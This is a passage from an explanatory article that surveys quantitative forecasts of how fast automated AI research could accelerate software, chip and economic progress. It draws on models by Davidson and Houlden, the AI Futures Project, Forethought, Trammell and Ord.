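| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed per doubling of AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for *r* implies a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. At the median values the acceleration is slight, with the second doubling of software taking about 3% less time than the first. Because *r* falls as software approaches its limits, every run eventually slows down.

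The simulation gives these probabilities:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that growing compute has supplied half of recent progress, so with compute fixed, software has to make six years' worth of progress to produce three years of overall progress.

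The one-year results mostly reflect the guess about the initial speed-up. If the pace of progress stayed constant after the jump, six years of software progress in one year would need a sixfold speed-up, which has a 60% chance under the range in the table. Twenty years of progress would need a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. Both probabilities almost match the simulation results, presumably because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down.

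The feedback loop matters more for short bursts. Three years of overall progress within four months would need an 18-fold speed-up. The chance that the initial speed-up is that large is only 21%, but in the simulation the chance of achieving this much progress in four months is 41%. Scarce experiment compute would reduce both the initial speed-up and *r*, so it could lower all of these probabilities.

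Progress from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took three years, and progress from there to OpenAI's o3 took another three. Six years of progress at recent rates would increase effective compute a million-fold. Greenblatt estimates this increase might mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual approach to full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but they also assumed a higher *r* and more room for improvement because this simulation starts earlier. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

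### Faster and slower forecasts

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Davidson and Houlden count a decade of software progress as five years of overall progress, so their simulation puts the probability of that speedup between 18% and 57%. A simpler estimate, which ignores any change after the initial jump, is about 42%. Their results therefore make Aschenbrenner's forecast plausible but a little less likely than not.

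Other forecasts differ much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI might plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind AI 2027.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has since built a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It puts less weight on efficiency trends and more on "research taste", the ability to choose research directions and learn from experiments. The central question is whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations,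 the doublings get faster.

Compute keeps growing in this model, so progress can be fast even when taste alone isn't enough. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from replacing a company's whole coding staff to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware work and a possible shift to research that needs less compute. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's, because the two sets start and end at different levels of ability.

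A model this detailed can go wrong in many ways. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters. Changing only the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reduces this dependence by also using AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. It finds that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

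### Three feedback loops

All these forecasts concentrate on software, but AI could also improve and build the chips it runs on. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, in an earlier analysis for Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance it accelerates alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and post-training | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 or 13 orders of magnitude |
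| Chip technology | Research on chips and the machines that make them | Many months to adopt new methods and print chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

The probabilities are rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The 50% for software is also slightly lower than the 60% in the later simulation.

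The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on finding new ideas. If robots can build more robots and everything else a chip factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in their design then makes production grow faster, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

A software explosion could therefore stall after gains of about three orders of magnitude, and a slower acceleration could begin years later, once AI has taken over chip design and production. Or it could gain six orders of magnitude or more within months and produce AI capable of shortening the hardware delays. If neither software nor chip design can sustain acceleration, an explosion might have to wait for robots and new factories. It would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 but could eventually become very fast.

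### How much room is left?

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and assume that training the first AI able to replace researchers takes 10<sup>28</sup>. Matching human efficiency would then be an improvement of four orders of magnitude. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen the estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

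They then list ways in which AI might learn more efficiently than people:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guess at the gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better-quality material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3- to 10-fold |
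| Better learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplying the low guesses gives a gain of about 7,000-fold, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extreme and might count some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. They then added the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning, which gave a range of 6 to 16.

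The first gain in the table has the most calculation behind it. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and a person who takes in one piece of data a second receives about 10<sup>9</sup> in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 10<sup>14</sup> parameters would need about two million times as much data as the person receives. Under the scaling rules for language models, a smaller model trained on more data could match the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. But those rules may not apply to brains, and the rate of one piece of data a second is arbitrary.

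Most of the other projected gains are guesses. By the usual estimate, language models became 22,000 times as efficient over about ten years, a little over four orders of magnitude. Even the low end of the range for future gains is far larger. The estimate of future gains also depends on how much compute it takes to train the first automated researchers. The analysis of the three loops assumes 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which puts AI five orders of magnitude behind human learning. It adds seven more for improvements beyond human efficiency, for a total of 12, although its summary gives 13.

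The hardware limits have a firmer basis in physics. Forethought expects chips to improve by about two orders of magnitude with current technology, and by about six if they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At the recent rate of 49% a year, six orders of magnitude would take about 35 years. Energy also limits chip production, which could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth and another nine using all the sun's output.

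Software and chip technology together could raise effective compute by about 18 orders of magnitude, and greater production on Earth would bring the total to 23. Forethought equates a gain of 13 orders of magnitude with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, if effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has so far.

Progress might end far below any physical limit. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not let current methods master fields that have no clear rule for scoring an answer. Progress could also stall for lack of training data, or because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

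### When software and hardware improve together

Because software and hardware gains multiply, two loops can accelerate together even if each would fade out alone.

Take an invented case in which *r* is 0.6 for software and 0.7 for hardware, and AI does all the research in both fields. Each doubling of research effort then has these effects:

- software becomes 2<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 1.5 times as efficient;
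- chips become 2<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 1.6 times as powerful;
- the AI workforce grows 2<sup>0.6 + 0.7</sup> ≈ 2.5-fold.

Either improvement alone would less than double the workforce, so progress would slow down, but both together would more than double it, so progress would accelerate. In this simple case, acceleration only requires the two values of *r* to add up to more than 1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

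AI doesn't have to do all the work in every field. In the simple case, suppose that each field's *r* counts in proportion to the share of its research that AI does. If AI does all software research with an *r* of 0.8 and 5% of hardware research with an *r* of 5, the total is

1 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05

which is just above the threshold. (The 5 is the historical estimate for AI chips, which may be too high.)

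In an illustrative calculation, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years, a result they explain for a wider audience in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods and services.

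Those low thresholds depend on σ being 1. If σ is lower, growth trails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly. And if the feedback only just passes the threshold, as in the case with a total of 1.05, explosive growth could still take many decades to develop.

A new design takes about 18 months to become a working chip. During that time, a laboratory with a software *r* of 0.8 would see progress slow after its initial jump. Better chips might restart the acceleration, but they would arrive too late to prevent the slowdown.

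### Why high returns still take time

Training runs are the main delay in the software loop. A laboratory that needs three months for each new model can train four a year, one after another. Fitting three years of progress, or a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute, into that year would require each model to have about 5.6 times as much effective compute as the last. Ten years of progress would require a 316-fold gain per model. Post-training can add improvements between runs, but fitting ten years of progress into one year looks much harder than fitting three.

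The laboratory could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train an equally good model in half the time, but the laboratory gives up the better model it could have trained in the full time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation that includes this trade-off. In a typical accelerating run, software efficiency has to double six times instead of five before the pace of progress doubles. The probabilities barely changed, partly because their estimate of the initial speed-up already allowed for training time.

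The AI Futures Project found a larger effect when it added a simulated training run to its model, which made very fast progress less likely. In a quarter of the simulations, one of its forecasters also sets a six-month minimum for the step from fully automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. This allows for delays that nobody has thought to model.

**Work that has to happen in sequence** limits how much a larger workforce can help. In standard growth models, research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and do a year's research in just over two hours. But they could not finish a week-long experiment in that time.

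Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds this limit to a growth model:

usable research effort = the smaller of available research effort and the amount that current tools can coordinate

Better tools can raise the second quantity. Faster chips shorten each experiment, and software for managing teams of agents lets more of them work on a project without duplicating effort. If these tools improve at least as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the standard models still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

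AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a small group of different people. Few researchers have studied how much extra agents help. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve the NanoGPT speedrun and measuring when adding more stops helping.

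These limits also affect technology outside AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) expects AI systems doing research to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, while fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

**The time between rounds of improvement** determines the final pace. Ord calls this the generation time and distinguishes it from the doubling time. If each round takes three months and makes AI four times as capable, the generation time is three months and the doubling time is six weeks. Larger gains per round can keep shortening the doubling time without shortening the generation time.

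Ord illustrates the difference with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. Now running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, and every later one takes three months, so growth reaches a steady 16-fold a year instead of becoming infinite.

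Ord considers some version of this likely. Progress would accelerate while AI replaced slow human work, settle at a much higher rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and slow down as AI approached its limits. Some rounds already take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, but the gains from this are limited if the model itself doesn't change. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

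Forethought guesses that effective compute could, at the theoretical maximum, double about once a day, roughly a hundred times its recent rate. Laboratories can already test some post-training improvements within a day, but those improvements would run out, and the length of training runs would again limit the pace. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, lists the time each generation takes among the factors researchers still need to study. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.
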